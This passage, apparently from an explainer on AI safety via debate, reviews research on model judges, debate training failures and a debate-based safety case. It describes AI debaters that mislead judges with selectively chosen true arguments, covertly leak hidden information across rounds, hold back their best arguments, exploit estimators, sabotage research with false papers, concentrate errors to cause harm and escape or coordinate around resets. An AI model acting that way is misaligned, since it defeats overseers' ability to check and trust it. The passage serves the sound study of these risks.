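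Kenton and colleagues call these tasks "fuzzy", and their examples include writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research. Most other tasks are partly fuzzy too. For example, a program should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. Developers need some source of reward for fuzzy tasks, and people cannot quickly assess an attempt that runs to millions of tokens, so Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to supply much of the reward whether or not debate is used. If they are right, the practical alternative to debate is a model judge that the generator can mislead with no opponent to point out the errors.

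A fuzzy question also often contains precise ones. A research plan may need 2,000 participants when its budget covers 200, or it may repeat an experiment that has already failed. A critic can point out such flaws and the judge can check them. In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, an opponent helped partly by producing evidence that a dishonest consultant would have withheld. Such evidence can improve a decision even if no single piece settles it.

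Once the checkable mistakes are gone, however, the outcome may depend on which side sounds more convincing. Even in mathematics, where the judge could check the argument, the trained critic used capital letters and insisted that flaws were catastrophic. A judge that has nothing to check has less protection against such tactics. The generator may also learn to avoid criticism instead of doing better work. Suppose an ambitious plan scores 0.9 without a critic and 0.4 with one, while a cautious plan scores 0.6 and 0.5. Training with the critic favours the cautious plan. That is the right result if the ambitious plan has a serious flaw, but it may have lost points only because it gave the critic more to attack.

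Honest debaters may also be unable to explain what they know. Buhl and colleagues note that good taste in research comes from experience with many projects, and that a step-by-step argument may not capture it. A false conclusion can look well supported if a debater changes the meaning of a word between subclaims. Calling a drug "safe" might mean in one subclaim that nobody died, and in another that nobody had side effects. A judge who sees only one of these subclaims cannot notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate has no rule against it.

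Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate training on fuzzy tasks. They suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for ground truth. But Liu and colleagues used a large model for this purpose, and the generator fooled it too, so experts would also need to read a sample of the answers.

### True arguments chosen for another purpose

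A debater can also give the correct answer, support it with only true statements, and still mislead. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) distinguish the *task objective*, which is what the game is meant to reward (such as winning the debate), from a *latent objective*, which is any other effect the debater pursues through its choice of arguments.

In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can show this in several ways. It can lead the judge to blame poor maintenance by choosing true evidence that points to neglect, although nobody asked about the cause. The critic has little reason to object, because showing that the evidence is one-sided would not refute the answer.

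Holland and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of doubly-efficient debate, a debater can reveal a lot about a hidden fact unrelated to the task while barely affecting its chance of winning. It does this by shifting its statements slightly over many rounds, in a direction that depends on the hidden fact. Larger shifts reveal more per round but make the debater likely to lose. Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, letting the critic challenge a consistent lean across several rounds as well as a single inaccurate statement. This leaves less room for such shifts but gives the judge more work, and the proof covers only this one strategy.

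The theorem is about how much information the debate record contains, not whether a reader changes their mind. The bridge example is closer to the practical concern, which is that a research assistant might report only correct findings and still steer its users towards a particular project through what it emphasises.

### From winning debates to trusted use

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one to find out what else must be true for good performance in debate to justify trusting a model.

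Buhl and colleagues consider a company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements. One copy of the model advises the developers and cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing research that would take a person one to two weeks. It returns a paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main concern is that this copy might sabotage the research by producing false results.

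The argument rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the game's equilibrium | Reward has levelled off, and tests show that no much better strategy remains untried | Nobody has a reliable test of this kind |
| Near equilibrium, at most a small share ε′ of answers are wrong | A proof about the rules, and evidence that human judgements are reliable | Unknown human biases, and arguments that may not be stable |
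| During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε | Debate about every answer and action, with regular retraining | Errors do their damage before retraining corrects them |
| Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome | Limits on what the model can affect, and an analysis of possible attacks | Attacks may need fewer errors than expected |

The first claim holds only if training draws out the model's real abilities, because a model that holds back its best arguments may appear to have nothing left to learn. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into debates that conveyed no information, and did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory do not ensure that training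 will produce the intended behaviour, and argue that the small scale of their experiment was not the only cause. But the result is weak evidence about capable models, because the debaters had only about one billion parameters and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training.

The second claim is difficult to support because people cannot check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that examines every argument and counterargument and asks for a human judgement at the end of every branch. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that these answers are mostly true. A proof about the debate rules can support the first part, but the second depends on the people judging. Their random mistakes should cancel out during training, but systematic ones will not. In mathematics,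 researchers can compare human judgements with known answers, but elsewhere they can look only for biases they already know about.

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, which leaves the gap that Holland and colleagues describe. Buhl and colleagues recognise that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims might miss statements that are true but misleading. They would therefore also hold debates about the model's individual actions while it prepares the paper. A series of harmless-looking choices could still add up to a misleading result.

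The third claim holds only if debate continues after the initial training. A developer who kept only the generator could not tell if it began behaving differently on unfamiliar tasks.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". In a November 2026 lecture on the risk of AI systems taking control from people, Christiano, a co-inventor of debate, called the available fixes "promising but partial" and said developers may need to slow down or stop.

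*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases in general depart from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides the reduction of hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have often used safety cases to justify a system after building it. The debate sketch partly meets this criticism because it includes retraining and checks during use. But it starts from a training method, and of the three threats it identifies, it addresses in detail only sabotage through false papers, not malicious code in the model's output or the model's escape from the datacentre.

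### Occasional errors and a single disaster

The fourth claim holds only where stakes are low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do little damage. If one decision can do at most ρ damage and the developers retrain the model after every k decisions, the damage before retraining is at most ρ × k. For example, if a bad decision wastes at most $1,000 of computing time and the developers retrain after every 500 decisions, they can lose at most $500,000 between retrainings. If one decision could cause an irreversible disaster, retraining would come too late.

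If the model takes 1,000 actions in each 12-hour run and 0.1% of them are bad, each run contains one bad action on average.

| Bad actions needed for serious harm | Chance of serious harm per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

The same error rate is tolerable in one case and disastrous in the other. Reducing the risk of even one bad action to 1% per run would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 checked actions without an error.

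A model that is trying to cause harm would not make errors at random. It could behave perfectly in four runs and take five bad actions in the fifth. The average would still be one bad action per run, but the chance of serious harm would be 20%, compared with 0.4% with random errors. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and want a calculation that allows for uncertainty about the error rate. They rely on resetting the datacentre to stop the model from continuing a plan across runs. This fails if the model can interfere with the reset, or if its copies can coordinate without communicating.

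As an additional check, another version of the model, trained for this purpose, debates the final paper several times. The developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently had a 20% chance of missing a false paper, all five debates would miss it in about 1 of 3,000 cases. But if the debates tend to miss the same errors, the later ones may catch almost nothing that the first one missed.

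For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating several possible actions before the model carries one out, but they do not expect this to be enough by itself. They also hope that methods for finding situations in which a model behaves badly could help developers prepare it for unfamiliar conditions. They are far from confident that either idea will work. In the nearer term, early systems could do safety research under tight restrictions, where occasional errors are tolerable, to help make later systems safe enough for high-stakes work.
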